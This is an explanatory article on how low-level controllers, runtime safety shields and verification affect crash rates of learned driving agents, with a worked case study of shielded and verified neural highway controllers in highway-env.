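# How low-level controllers and short-horizon safety checks change the crash rates of learned driving agents

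## What lies between a learned policy and the wheels

A learned driving agent is a program that has learned to drive from data, either by imitating recorded drivers or by trial and error in a simulator. Its core is a policy, a learned function, usually a neural network, that maps the car's observations (camera images, the positions of other vehicles, its own speed, the route) to a proposed next action. In most systems, other software stands between that proposal and the wheels. A low-level controller, a conventional feedback rule with a few fixed parameters, may turn a proposed path or speed into steering, throttle and brake. A shield may test each proposal against the next few seconds of traffic and replace it if a collision looks likely. Engineers also call a shield a guard, filter, monitor, supervisor or verifier, and people who work on aircraft tend to call it run time assurance.

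The controller, safety wrapper and recovery mechanism are small next to the network, and driving papers often give them only a paragraph in an appendix, but they matter a good deal to whether the car crashes. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge in their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that these parts often explain a car's behaviour as much as the network's main architecture does in closed-loop tests, where the agent's actions change what it meets next. A crash rate from such a test measures the policy, controller and safety wrapper together, even when the paper credits it to the policy.

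### From observation to tyre force

Picture a car doing 5 m/s (18 km/h) in town while a van ahead starts to slow.

Under direct control, the policy itself outputs steering and acceleration, or throttle and brake. MetaDrive's *Action and Policy*, a documentation page for a driving simulator, describes a policy that outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. The simulator multiplies the first by the largest steering angle and turns the front wheels by the result. The second applies engine force if it is positive and the brakes if it is negative, on all four wheels, in proportion to the maximum force. For the van, the policy might output 0 and −0.4, which applies the brakes at 40% of their strength. A fraction of a second later, the policy receives a new observation and outputs two new numbers. MetaDrive also varies the maximum forces from vehicle to vehicle, so −0.4 produces a different deceleration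 in a different car, and a direct-control policy has to learn how the car responds as well as how to drive in traffic.

The alternative is for the policy to propose where the car should be and leave the pedals and steering to low-level controllers. *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual arrangement. The policy outputs a series of waypoints, positions that the car should reach at fixed time intervals. One controller uses the throttle and brake to reach a target speed, calculated from the distance between successive waypoints. Another steers towards a target heading, calculated from the direction between them. To slow for the van, the policy places its waypoints closer together. Waypoints spaced 0.4 m apart at intervals of 0.1 seconds give a target speed of 4 m/s. The car is travelling at 5 m/s, so the controller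 brakes. Proposals can also be coarser. MetaDrive has a mode in which the policy picks only "left", "keep" or "right" and a controller does the steering. The simpler traffic simulator highway-env has a similar controller built in.

A path is convenient for safety work because software can check whether it leads to a collision or off the road before the car follows it. To check a steering angle and a brake force, software must first predict where they will take the car. However, the car follows a path only as well as its controller allows.

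Either design can include a shield, a final check before commands reach the actuators that move the steering, throttle and brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a mapping from the system's state and a desired command to an actual command. The actual command should first keep the system within its safety limits and then stay as close as possible to the desired one, so the shield usually passes the command through unchanged. In the example, the shield takes the brake command of 0.4 and projects the motion of the car and van a couple of seconds ahead. If they would still collide, it substitutes full braking, and each such change is called an intervention.

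Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with a case in which a human plays the role of the policy. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It didn't need a model of the pilot to do this. Similarly, engineers can verify a small shield without verifying the neural network behind it, and they need not repeat the work each time someone retrains the network. They do need a good model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee lapses when reality departs far from the model. A car's surroundings are harder to model than the ground beneath an F-16, because other drivers move.

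### Proportional and PID control

The simplest feedback rule is proportional control, which multiplies the error (the target minus the actual value) by a fixed number called the gain. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a comparison of driving planners in the urban driving simulator CARLA, lists the settings of a real controller, including a speed gain of 5.0. If the target is 4 m/s and the car is moving at 3.9 m/s, the error is 0.1 m/s and the proportional throttle is 0.5, or half of full throttle.

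Used alone, proportional control has a well-known flaw. The throttle shrinks along with the error, and the car settles at the point where the remaining throttle just balances drag and slope. If holding speed takes a throttle of 0.3, the car sits at 3.94 m/s and never reaches 4. A PID controller (for proportional, integral, derivative) cures this with two more terms:

throttle = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated past error + Kd × rate of change of error

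The integral term grows while the car stays below its target speed, which removes the leftover error. The derivative term responds to how quickly the error is changing, easing off the throttle as the car nears its target speed to limit overshoot. In the Bench2Drive controller, the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 5.0, 0.5 and 1.0 for speed and 0.75, 0.75 and 0.3 for steering, and both use the last 40 errors.

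The controller also follows some cruder rules. It brakes when the target speed drops below 0.4 m/s or when the car exceeds its target by more than 10%. It treats any speed error above 0.25 m/s as 0.25 m/s, caps the throttle at 0.75, and cuts the throttle above 5 m/s. On a level road, the car will therefore not reach 10 m/s even if the proposed path requires it. The target speed is also an average over the whole path, so a path that starts at 4 m/s and slows evenly to a stop gives the same target as one at a steady 2 m/s.

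Identical waypoints can produce different driving because teams use different controllers. The Bench2Drive controller steers towards a single point about 4 m ahead. *Learning by Cheating* (2019), an earlier CARLA system, fits a circular arc to all the waypoints and steers towards a point on that arc. Fitting the arc averages out errors in individual waypoints. Its designers tuned the controller's settings on some of the training routes.

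### Stopping distance and the RSS gap

A short-horizon check, the test that a shield runs, should count a state as safe only if some available command can keep the car from crashing from then on. For a car approaching a wall, that means it can stop in the distance left. Checking only for contact at the current moment would detect the danger too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but cannot avoid it with any use of the pedals.

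Stopping distance has two parts. During the delay *t* before the brakes bite, the car keeps its speed *v* and covers *v* × *t*. After that it slows at a constant rate *b*. Coming to rest takes *v*/*b* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which makes *v*²/(2*b*). The total is

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*b*)

A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay covers 12.5 m during the delay and 52.1 m while braking, for a total stopping distance of 64.6 m.

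A car that follows another does not need all of that, because the lead car also takes some distance to stop. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built a set of rules on this idea at the company Mobileye and named it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Their worst case on a single lane runs as follows. The lead car, at speed *u*, suddenly brakes at the hardest rate that the rules allow for, *B*. The car behind takes the time *t* to respond and then brakes at *b* or harder. The lead car covers *u*²/(2*B*) before it stops, and the gap has to make up the difference:

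required gap = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because *B* is larger than *b*. Once the cars have equal speeds, the lead car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

If the lead car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m. The required gap is then 64.6 − 25 = 39.6 m, or roughly 1.6 seconds of travel for the following car. With a gap of 30 m, the following car would hit the stationary lead car at almost 11 m/s, close to 40 km/h.

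The original formula also includes a term for the rear car's acceleration during the delay, since the car might speed up if the policy has just opened the throttle. The calculation above sets that acceleration to zero. With an acceleration of 2 m/s², the required gap rises to 44 m.

When the gap falls below the required one, RSS prescribes a "proper response". The rear car may not exceed the permitted acceleration during the delay, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never runs into the car ahead, so long as the car ahead does not brake harder than *B* or reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the same lengthwise case in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions.

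The proof holds for any parameter values, but *B* is hard to choose because the car behind cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. Raising *B* protects against harder braking by the lead car than a low value would cover, but it also makes the car drive more timidly. With no upper limit on *B*, the last term vanishes and the gap in the example grows to the full 64.6 m, as if every car ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption, and they want regulators to set the values. The other checks that engineers put on learned drivers involve some form of the same trade-off between safety and progress.

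### What happens to a rejected proposal

When the shield finds a proposed action unsafe, it must replace that action with another. For example, the policy might propose an acceleration of +1 m/s² when the check finds that only accelerations of −2 m/s² or lower keep the car clear of the one ahead. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) classify the methods by how they change the action.

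If the policy picks from a short list of actions, the shield can make it choose another allowed action. For example, suppose the list is +1, 0, −2 and −4 m/s², with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If the shield removes +1 and 0 and rescales the remaining probabilities, the policy picks −2 two-thirds of the time and −4 one-third of the time. Krasowski and colleagues call this masking. Alternatively, the policy ranks its options and the shield carries out the highest-ranked one that passes the check. The car still takes an action that the policy rated, but the check has to run on several actions at every step, and on all of them for a full mask.

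When commands vary continuously, the shield can replace a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. If the check permits only commands of −2 or lower, a proposal of +1 becomes −2 and a proposal of −3 goes through unchanged. Barrier functions are a common way to define the limit. Choosing the nearest permitted command changes the policy's output as little as possible, but every corrected command lies exactly on the boundary of what the check permits, so any error in the sensors or the traffic model directly reduces the safety margin.

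A shield that switches to a fallback drops the policy's proposed action and carries out a fixed manoeuvre, most often braking. In the example, the car might brake at 6 m/s² whatever the policy had proposed. Engineers have only one manoeuvre to verify, and Krasowski and colleagues note that this may be the only feasible choice in complex scenes, where working out the whole set of safe actions takes too long. A fallback works only from states it can recover from, so the shield has to switch early enough. Designers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) deals with this problem in the Simplex architecture, an established design that pairs a high-performance controller with a more trustworthy backup, and treats the whole scheme as dependent on the switching rule.

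Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, nearest-command correction and masking on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe, and replacing the unsafe action gave the best average performance. Neither task includes other traffic, so the ranking may not apply to driving.

With any of these corrections, a sound check may reject a safe proposal, but it never passes an unsafe one if its model is right. This caution reduces progress. Guan and colleagues describe deadlock, cars that freeze or crawl, and abrupt braking that raises the risk of a collision from behind. They ask researchers to report how often a shield intervenes and how it affects progress, along with the crashes.

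### Counting crashes

Researchers count crashes per episode (one simulated drive, often of fixed length), per route, or per kilometre. A crash rate of 2% per episode means about 20 crashes per 1,000 km if each episode covers 1 km (40 seconds at 25 m/s), while 2% per route means 2 crashes over the same distance if each route is 10 km long. Rates per episode can also make a car look safe because it hardly moves, so many benchmarks include progress in the result. Bench2Drive reports a success rate, the share of routes completed within its rules, and a driving score, which is route progress scaled down for each infraction.

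Results from different simulators are not comparable even after their units are converted. *Bench2Drive-Plan* ran one planner, PLUTO, on two benchmarks, with training data from each. On 220 CARLA routes, PLUTO had a success rate of 35.9%. On NAVSIM, which uses recordings of real drives, it scored 97.4 out of 100 for avoiding collisions that would be its own fault. But a NAVSIM trial lasts four seconds, and the surrounding traffic follows its recording regardless of what the car does, so neither figure can be converted into the other. Small choices also change scores within a single benchmark. When the same researchers cropped the lane map around the car before giving it to another planner, that planner's driving score in CARLA rose from 37.8 to 58.8. According to Guan and colleagues, a CARLA result can also change with the simulator version, the route set, the software that drives the other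 cars and the random seed. The useful comparison is therefore between runs of the same policy on the same routes, with and without a given component.

Even that comparison has a weakness, which follows from an argument by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. A simulator that predicts one policy's real accident rate very well can still miss accidents caused by a modified policy, if the new policy very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers but not simulated ones. Adding a shield changes the driving in this way. A car that brakes hard for no visible reason may cause trouble on a real road that it never causes among simulated drivers with perfect reactions.

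Then there is the matter of small numbers. Suppose a shielded car completes 1,000 trials with no crash. If its true crash probability per trial is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^1000. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A run of 1,000 trials without a crash supports a crash rate of at most about 0.3%, or one in 330. It does not distinguish a perfect car from one that crashes once in 500 trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the formula for this limit for small medical trials, where the same problem arises with side effects. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of crash-free trials. Completing Bench2Drive's 220 routes without a crash would support a limit of only about 1.4%, and a limit of one in 10,000 takes some 30,000 crash-free trials.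 If the policy crashed ten times in 1,000 trials without the shield and never with it, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If it crashed only once without the shield, the test provides almost no evidence that the shield helps.

All this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the driving of interest. A thousand replays of one scene with the same random seed count as a single trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a study finds no harm, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions also apply to tests of driving agents. Because crashes are rare on public roads, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover millions of miles, and possibly billions, to demonstrate their reliability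 in terms of injuries and deaths.

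## A highway driver that passed its tests and crashed when the car ahead braked

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, trained a neural network to follow other cars along a simulated highway. In ordinary traffic it completed 1,000 trials without a crash, which supports a crash rate of at most about 0.3% per trial. When they made the car ahead brake hard and weakened the brakes of the network's own car, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 trials. The same network had no crashes when either of two shields was added.

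The problem came from a challenge at the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods, the mathematical study of whether software meets its specification. The network controlled only the car's speed, in a single lane of the highway-env simulator. Its inputs were the exact positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others. Before the researchers could prove anything about the car, they had to establish what the network's commands did, which depended heavily on the simulator's built-in controller.

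### What "slower" means in highway-env

The Farama Foundation's *Actions*, a page of the simulator's documentation, describes three ways for a policy to command the car. ContinuousAction gives the policy direct control, with at most 5 m/s² of acceleration or braking and at most 45 degrees of steering, according to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.action*. DiscreteAction restricts direct control to a few fixed levels, three by default, so a policy that controls only speed chooses between −5, 0 and +5 m/s². DiscreteMetaAction puts low-level controllers between the policy and the car. The policy picks "faster", "slower", "idle", "lane left" or "lane right" to change a target speed or lane.

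Highway driving uses meta-actions by default. According to the Farama Foundation's *Highway* page, the policy decides once per second, while the simulated physics advances 15 times per second. Seven of the ten driving tasks on the foundation's *Environments* page use some form of discrete command by default. The other three, parking, the racetrack and lane keeping, use continuous control by default.

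The Farama Foundation's *Control* page describes a purely proportional speed controller that outputs an acceleration. Its gain is 1/0.6, or about 1.67 per second, in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*. The default physics has no drag or slopes, so the car settles at its target speed. After one second, about 17% of the original speed error remains.

The "slower" action lowers the target speed, but the car brakes only if it is travelling faster than the new target. Prebet and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s. When the policy selects "slower", the target drops to 15 m/s, which is still above the car's speed, so the car speeds up. With the gain above, it starts accelerating at 8.3 m/s² and reaches about 14 m/s by the next decision. Direct braking at 5 m/s² would have slowed it to 5 m/s in the same time. Similarly,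 "faster" can brake a car that is already well above its target.

The simulator's current code instead finds the listed speed nearest to the car's actual speed and moves one place up or down the list from there. The agents supplied with the challenge had a list from 0 to 40 m/s in steps of 5, so under the current rule "slower" at 10 m/s would set a target of 5 m/s and the car would brake. But the default list contains only 20, 25 and 30 m/s, so a car at 10 m/s gets a target of 20 m/s and accelerates at nearly 17 m/s² even if the policy picks "slower". No sequence of commands can keep a car below 20 m/s, so a policy with these defaults will eventually hit a stationary car in its lane unless it can change lanes.

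An acceleration of 17 m/s² is more than a road car can manage. The speed controller has no acceleration limit, whereas direct control is capped at 5 m/s². Two policies that face identical traffic but use different action types are therefore driving cars with different acceleration and braking limits, so a difference in their crash rates may have little to do with what they learned.

The steering controller is just as unrealistic. It first converts the car's distance from the centre of the target lane into a sideways speed. It then finds the heading that would produce this speed, adds the direction of the lane slightly ahead of the car, and turns the front wheels to reach the resulting heading. For a car travelling at 25 m/s, 4 m from the centre of its new lane, the controller sets a sideways speed of 6.7 m/s, a heading 15 degrees off the lane's direction, and a wheel angle of about 15 degrees.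 Cornering at that speed and wheel angle would require a sideways acceleration of more than 3 g, while ordinary tyres can manage about 1 g. The simulated car doesn't skid because friction is optional in highway-env and the meta-actions use the version without it.

Under the challenge's written specification, a brake command decelerates the car. Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as authoritative, so they switched the simulator to DiscreteAction and trained a new network that could brake, idle or accelerate directly. They concede that someone else might have kept the meta-actions and built a different mathematical model around the proportional controller. That would also have been reasonable, but combining the meta-actions with the specification's model would not work, because a shield that treats "slower" as braking will approve a command that speeds the car up.

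The switch can also introduce a bug, because the simulator takes the range of accelerations as a pair, minimum and maximum. If a programmer supplies the three intended actions instead (−5, 0 and +5), the code uses the first two as the range and gives the policy the actions −5, −2.5 and 0. The program raises no error, but the car can never accelerate.

### The gap that the proof requires

The proof rests on a rule for deciding which commands are safe at a given moment. In the notation of the RSS formula, the network's car travels at *v* and can count on braking at *b*, while the lead car travels at *u* and brakes at *B* at the hardest. If both brake now, they stay apart as long as

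gap > *v*²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

where the gap runs from bumper to bumper. A state that satisfies this inequality is recoverable, meaning that braking from now on will prevent a crash.

The network may want to do something other than brake, however, and its command stays in force until the next decision, up to *T* seconds later. With an acceleration of *a*, the car covers *vT* + *aT*²/2 in that time and reaches a speed of *v* + *aT*. Braking from there takes another (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*). The sum of the two distances can be rearranged into the old braking distance, *v*²/(2*b*), plus a correction:

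correction = (1 + *a*/*b*) × (*vT* + *aT*²/2)

The second bracket is the distance covered before the next decision, and the *a*/*b* in the first accounts for the change in speed over that time. The full condition is

gap > *v*²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*) + (1 + *a*/*b*) × (*vT* + *aT*²/2)

The rule handles two cases separately. If the car would come to rest before the next decision, the rule uses the stopping distance at the commanded deceleration. If the car is braking harder than *b*, the rule still uses only *b*, because the harder braking may not last.

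If two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the policy makes one decision per second, and *b* and *B* are both 5 m/s², the two braking distances cancel and only the correction remains. The correction is 0 m for braking, 25 m for holding speed and 55 m for accelerating at 5 m/s². At a gap of 40 m, the car may therefore hold its speed but not accelerate at 5 m/s². RSS with the same settings requires 55 m for every action, because its formula assumes full acceleration during the delay. The condition of Prebet and colleagues uses the proposed acceleration instead, so a shield built on it can override the policy less often.

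The required gaps depend heavily on *b*, the weakest guaranteed braking. If *b* falls to 3 m/s² while the lead car can still brake at 5 m/s², the gaps rise to 42 m for braking, 67 m for holding speed and 115 m for accelerating.

The rule checks only one decision ahead, but its guarantee holds for a trip of any length. After a command that passes the check, braking at the next decision will still prevent a crash. If the network's next command fails the check, the car brakes instead, and if it passes, the same reasoning applies to the decision after that. Prebet and colleagues proved this in the theorem prover KeYmaera X for a lead car that may change its acceleration at any time and a network whose decisions come at irregular intervals of up to *T*. They also proved the case in which the network's car is in front and its fallback is to accelerate away from the car behind.

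### Overwriting a command and choosing the next best

The researchers used the proved rule to derive a formula that determines whether the chosen command is safe, given the positions, the speeds and the network's three outputs. A computer can evaluate this formula at every decision. They used it to build two shields.

VeriPhy is a fallback shield. The car carries out the network's command if it passes and brakes if it fails. The other shield uses Justified Speculative Control (JSC) and is a form of masking. It works out which of the three commands are safe and takes the one the network rates highest. In the example with a 40 m gap, suppose the network rates accelerating highest and idling second. VeriPhy rejects the acceleration and brakes, while JSC rules it out and idles, so the car holds its speed.

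JSC's original design included a further test, which applied the restriction only while the world's behaviour matched the model behind the proof. In highway-env, mismatches were so frequent that this test would have switched the shield off most of the time, so the researchers reduced it to checking whether the car was in a recoverable state. They also had to widen the permitted range of speeds, because the simulator sometimes produced values that the model excluded. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics* shows how this can happen. The default speed limits are −40 and 40 m/s, so a car that keeps braking after it has stopped begins to reverse.

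Each combination of traffic and shield had 1,000 trials. The reward in the table is the simulator's score for a trial, which rises with speed and falls with a collision.

| Traffic | No shield | VeriPhy | JSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% crashes, reward 17.63 | 0% crashes, reward 16.72 | 0% crashes, reward 17.63 |
| Lead car brakes hard, own brakes weaker | 99.6% crashes, reward 5.44 | 0% crashes, reward 16.47 | 0% crashes, reward 16.47 |

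Chance cannot explain a drop from 996 crashes to none. Every trial began in a recoverable state, so all 996 crashes were avoidable at the start. This setup also favors the shields, since no shield can prevent a crash when the car starts too close to another car. Prebet and colleagues had to thin out the traffic to find enough suitable starts, so the results provide little evidence about dense traffic.

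The hard-braking test changed both the lead car's behaviour and the strength of the network's brakes. A car that had learned to rely on full braking would have struggled with weaker brakes even behind a gentler driver. The 99.6% figure is good evidence that the network could not cope with the two changes together, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

In ordinary traffic, VeriPhy lowered the reward by about 5%, while JSC had no measurable effect on it, probably because the two shields correct commands differently. JSC idled in 6.3% of time steps, and VeriPhy never did. VeriPhy passes every safe command through unchanged, so the network must rarely, if ever, have chosen to idle when idling was safe. It mostly alternated between full acceleration and full braking, and JSC added idling as an intermediate option. JSC's advantage disappeared in the hard-braking trials, where the shields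 were most needed and the reward was the same with either one. The paper does not give the number of interventions, which would have helped explain why JSC left the reward in ordinary traffic unchanged.

A more cautious rule can slow an agent by far more than 5%. For the same challenge, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues put an RSS-based shield around the supplied agents (*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*). The shielded agents crashed once, compared with 210 crashes without the shield, 200 of which involved agents that earned rewards for crashing. However, the strictest rule cut the distance an ordinary agent drove in 100 seconds from 0.97 km to 0.08 km.

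### Traffic that hardly ever brakes

The network had little opportunity to learn about emergency braking. In highway-env the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that physicists devised to study traffic jams. With the settings in the Farama Foundation's *Behavior* page, a car's acceleration is

3 × [1 − (speed / desired speed)⁴ − (desired distance / actual distance)²]

The desired distance is 10 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 seconds, and it increases when the car is closing in on the one ahead. At 25 m/s behind a car travelling at the same speed, it is 47.5 m. A driver that follows this rule slows early and smoothly, and has no reason to brake when the road ahead is empty. This behaviour is fine for studying congestion, but it leaves out the most important event for training a learned driver, which is the car ahead suddenly stopping.

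Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to what happens in training, so an event that almost never occurs there has almost no effect on the policy. If the lead car never brakes, neither a long gap nor a short one is penalised, so the reward for speed favours the short gap.

Prebet and colleagues suspect that the starting positions made matters worse because they covered only a small part of what the specification allowed. The simulator's code supports this. When the simulator places a car at random, it draws the speed from a narrow band, either 23 to 25 m/s or 70% to 80% of the lane's limit, and varies the spacing by at most 10% in either direction. A thousand trials drawn this way are fairly similar, and the 0.3% limit on the crash rate is valid only for traffic generated this way.

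To check situations the generator hadn't produced, the researchers used verification, which examines the network itself and needs no traffic. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had developed a method called VerSAILLE that uses a safety proof like the one above to reduce the problem to whether the network ever picks a command that fails the check in a recoverable state. A program called NCubeV then searches all possible inputs for such a state. If it finds none, the network is safe without a shield, for trips of any length. Otherwise, it returns every region of positions and speeds where the network picks a failing command.

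For the first network, which had two layers of 256 neurons, the search took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 regions. An input in one of these regions violates the rule but may not lead to a crash, because the lead car may keep a steady speed. So the researchers ran simulations from representative inputs. They found 538 crashes in the same ordinary traffic in which the network had just driven 1,000 trials without crashing. Braking would have prevented all 538. When the lead car braked hard, they found 3,593 crashes.

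These counts come from a deliberate search for failures, so they cannot be used to estimate crash rates. They do show that the ordinary simulator could produce crashes that did not occur in 1,000 random trials.

### A retrained network and 11,059 unsafe regions

The first network may have failed because it had never encountered hard braking, so Prebet and colleagues included it when they trained a second. At every decision, each car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and once it started, it kept braking. On average, a car began a stop within seven decisions. They also started 80% of the training runs in recoverable states, so that the network would encounter many dangers it could still escape. To make verification faster, they shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons.

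In the hard-braking test, the second network had no crashes in 1,000 trials and a reward of 16.08, without any shield. Testing alone would suggest that better training had solved the problem. However, the comparison with the first network's 996 crashes is not quite fair, because the second network's car always had its full 5 m/s² of braking.

Verification took 1.9 hours and returned 11,059 unsafe regions. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 behind a hard-braking lead car.

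Both totals are higher than for the first network, but the second was not necessarily the worse driver. The researchers verified the first network with one other car on the road and the second with up to four, which allows many more situations to go wrong. The number of regions also doesn't measure their size. The result does show that a network can pass its test and still be unsafe, since retraining removed the failures that the test could find but left thousands of others.

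A shield derived from a proof would have caught the unsafe choices of both networks with the same formula. It would also work unchanged for a third network, as long as the commands still meant the same thing.

### Crashes that come from the simulator's time step

When the researchers replayed the second network's crashes with the car braking fully from the start, it still crashed in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and in 40 behind the hard-braking car, even though all of these began in states from which, according to the proof, braking should have been enough to avoid a crash.

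The cause was the way that the simulator moves cars. The proof treats motion as continuous. Highway-env advances in small steps, and in each step of length *dt* it moves the car by its old speed times *dt* and only afterwards reduces the speed. This is Euler's method, the simplest way to approximate continuous motion. A braking car slows during the step in reality, so the simulated one travels too far, by *b* × *dt*²/2. It needs *v*/(*b* × *dt*) steps to stop, and the excess adds up to

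extra stopping distance = *v* × *dt*/2

At 25 m/s, the car rolls 1.25 m too far with 10 steps per second and about 13 cm too far with 100. If the lead car is braking to a stop, it rolls too far as well, so the error in the final gap is only (*v* − *u*) × *dt*/2. For a car going 10 m/s faster than the one ahead, at 10 steps per second, the error is half a metre, which is enough to turn a stop that should have ended 30 cm short of the lead car into a collision.

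Prebet and colleagues call these Euler crashes and show one that occurs at 10 steps per second but not at 100. When they shortened the time step, almost all of the crashes caused by the network's own decisions remained, so the time step does not explain the thousands of failures that verification had found.

A coarse simulation can create false crashes, but it can also hide narrow ones, because an accelerating car travels too short a distance in each step and a braking lead car rolls slightly too far. An error of half a metre matters for a shield whose corrections take the car right up to the limit of what its rule permits. A designer can shorten the time step or add a metre or two to the required gap.

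### What has to be true on the road

The proof holds only if the shield receives exact positions and speeds, which a simulator provides. An error in position changes the calculated gap by the same amount, but an error in speed has a larger effect. With *B* at 5 m/s², a shield that uses 25 m/s for a lead car travelling at 24 m/s will overestimate that car's stopping distance by almost 5 m. Missing observations can make the check fail completely. The single crash that Bombarda and colleagues recorded with their shield active happened on a three-lane road, where the agent could observe only the four nearest cars ahead. Cars in other lanes filled those four places, and the shield did not detect the car in the agent's lane until too late.

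Both braking limits must be known in advance. The network's own limit, *b*, depends on tyres, load and weather. In the earlier example, lowering *b* from 5 to 3 m/s² raised the gap required for braking from zero to 42 m. The lead car's limit, *B*, has to cover anything that car might do, including running into the back of a lorry, which would stop it much faster than its brakes could. When Prebet and colleagues verified the second network with several cars ahead, they excluded this case by assuming that each car was slower than the one in front of it.

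The model also contains only two cars. A car's fallback is to brake if it is behind the other car and to accelerate if it is in front. A car in the middle of a queue may need to do both, and neither proof alone establishes which should take priority.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that nobody changes lane. It relies on each recoverable state leading to another, and a car that cuts in can create a state that isn't recoverable. Suppose both cars are doing 25 m/s, the braking limits are 3 m/s² for the shielded car and 5 m/s² for the newcomer, and the newcomer pulls in 20 m ahead. The rule requires a gap of 42 m even if the shielded car brakes, so no command passes the check. The shield would brake anyway, and the gap would soon widen if the newcomer kept its speed. But if the newcomer braked hard, the shielded car would hit it.

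## Checks that look a few seconds ahead in merging and crossing traffic

The proof behind the highway shields of Prebet and colleagues assumes that nobody changes lane. This assumption constantly fails at on-ramps and junctions, where other cars come in from the side. Many shields for such traffic instead forecast the motion of nearby cars over some period and reject a proposal if the paths meet. The period must be long enough to leave time to brake but short enough for the forecast to be reliable.

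### How long the forecast has to be

The simplest forecast assumes that the car keeps its speed *v* and that the obstacle stands still. With a look-ahead of *H* seconds, the check predicts a collision once the obstacle is within *v* × *H*. The car then needs its full stopping distance, *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*b*), for a delay *t* and a braking rate *b*. The warning comes in time only if *v* × *H* is at least that long. Dividing both by *v* gives

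*H* ≥ *t* + *v*/(2*b*)

The last term is half the time the car takes to stop.

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² with no delay needs a check that looks at least 1.25 seconds ahead to stop before a stationary obstacle. If the check looks only one second ahead, braking starts 15 m from the obstacle. Stopping takes 18.75 m, so the car hits it at about 6.7 m/s (24 km/h). A half-second delay before braking raises the impact speed to 11.6 m/s. At 25 m/s with the same delay, the check must look at least 2.6 seconds ahead, or 4.7 seconds on a wet road that halves the braking rate. A check that runs only at intervals must look one interval further ahead, since an obstacle can come within range just after a check.

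If the obstacle is a car that keeps a steady speed, the closing speed replaces *v*, and a shorter look-ahead is enough. But when one car follows another 10 m behind, both at 25 m/s, the check passes for any value of *H* because its forecast leaves out braking by the lead car. The RSS formula requires a gap of 25.5 m if the lead car can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second.

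A shield can instead allow for everything other drivers might do. A car that may speed up or brake at 8 m/s² could be anywhere within 4 m of its expected position after one second, and as much as 36 m past it after three. Pek and Althoff point out in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* that the regions other cars could occupy can grow so quickly that the shield often rejects the planned motion and leaves its own car without a safe path.

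### A verified stop at the end of every plan

In Pek and Althoff's method, the software approves only the beginning of each plan. It finds the last point along the intended path from which the car can still escape, whatever other road users legally do. At that point it attaches an emergency manoeuvre, called a fail-safe trajectory. The car may start on the plan only if both the beginning and the emergency manoeuvre pass the check.

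For example, suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, the check must approve its next 0.4 seconds of motion, and its emergency manoeuvre is to brake at 8 m/s². The car would cover 6 m in those 0.4 seconds and another 14 m while braking, so the check has to find about 20 m of road clear over 2.3 seconds. The result doesn't depend on what the policy would do after the first 0.4 seconds.

Pek and Althoff sketch a proof that this keeps the car safe indefinitely, using the same step-by-step reasoning that Prebet and colleagues applied to single commands. While the car drives the approved part of its plan, the software tries to verify the next plan. If it can't, the car finishes the old plan, including the manoeuvre at the end. That manoeuvre is still safe because the original check allowed for every legal move the other cars could make. The argument holds for any path among any number of cars.

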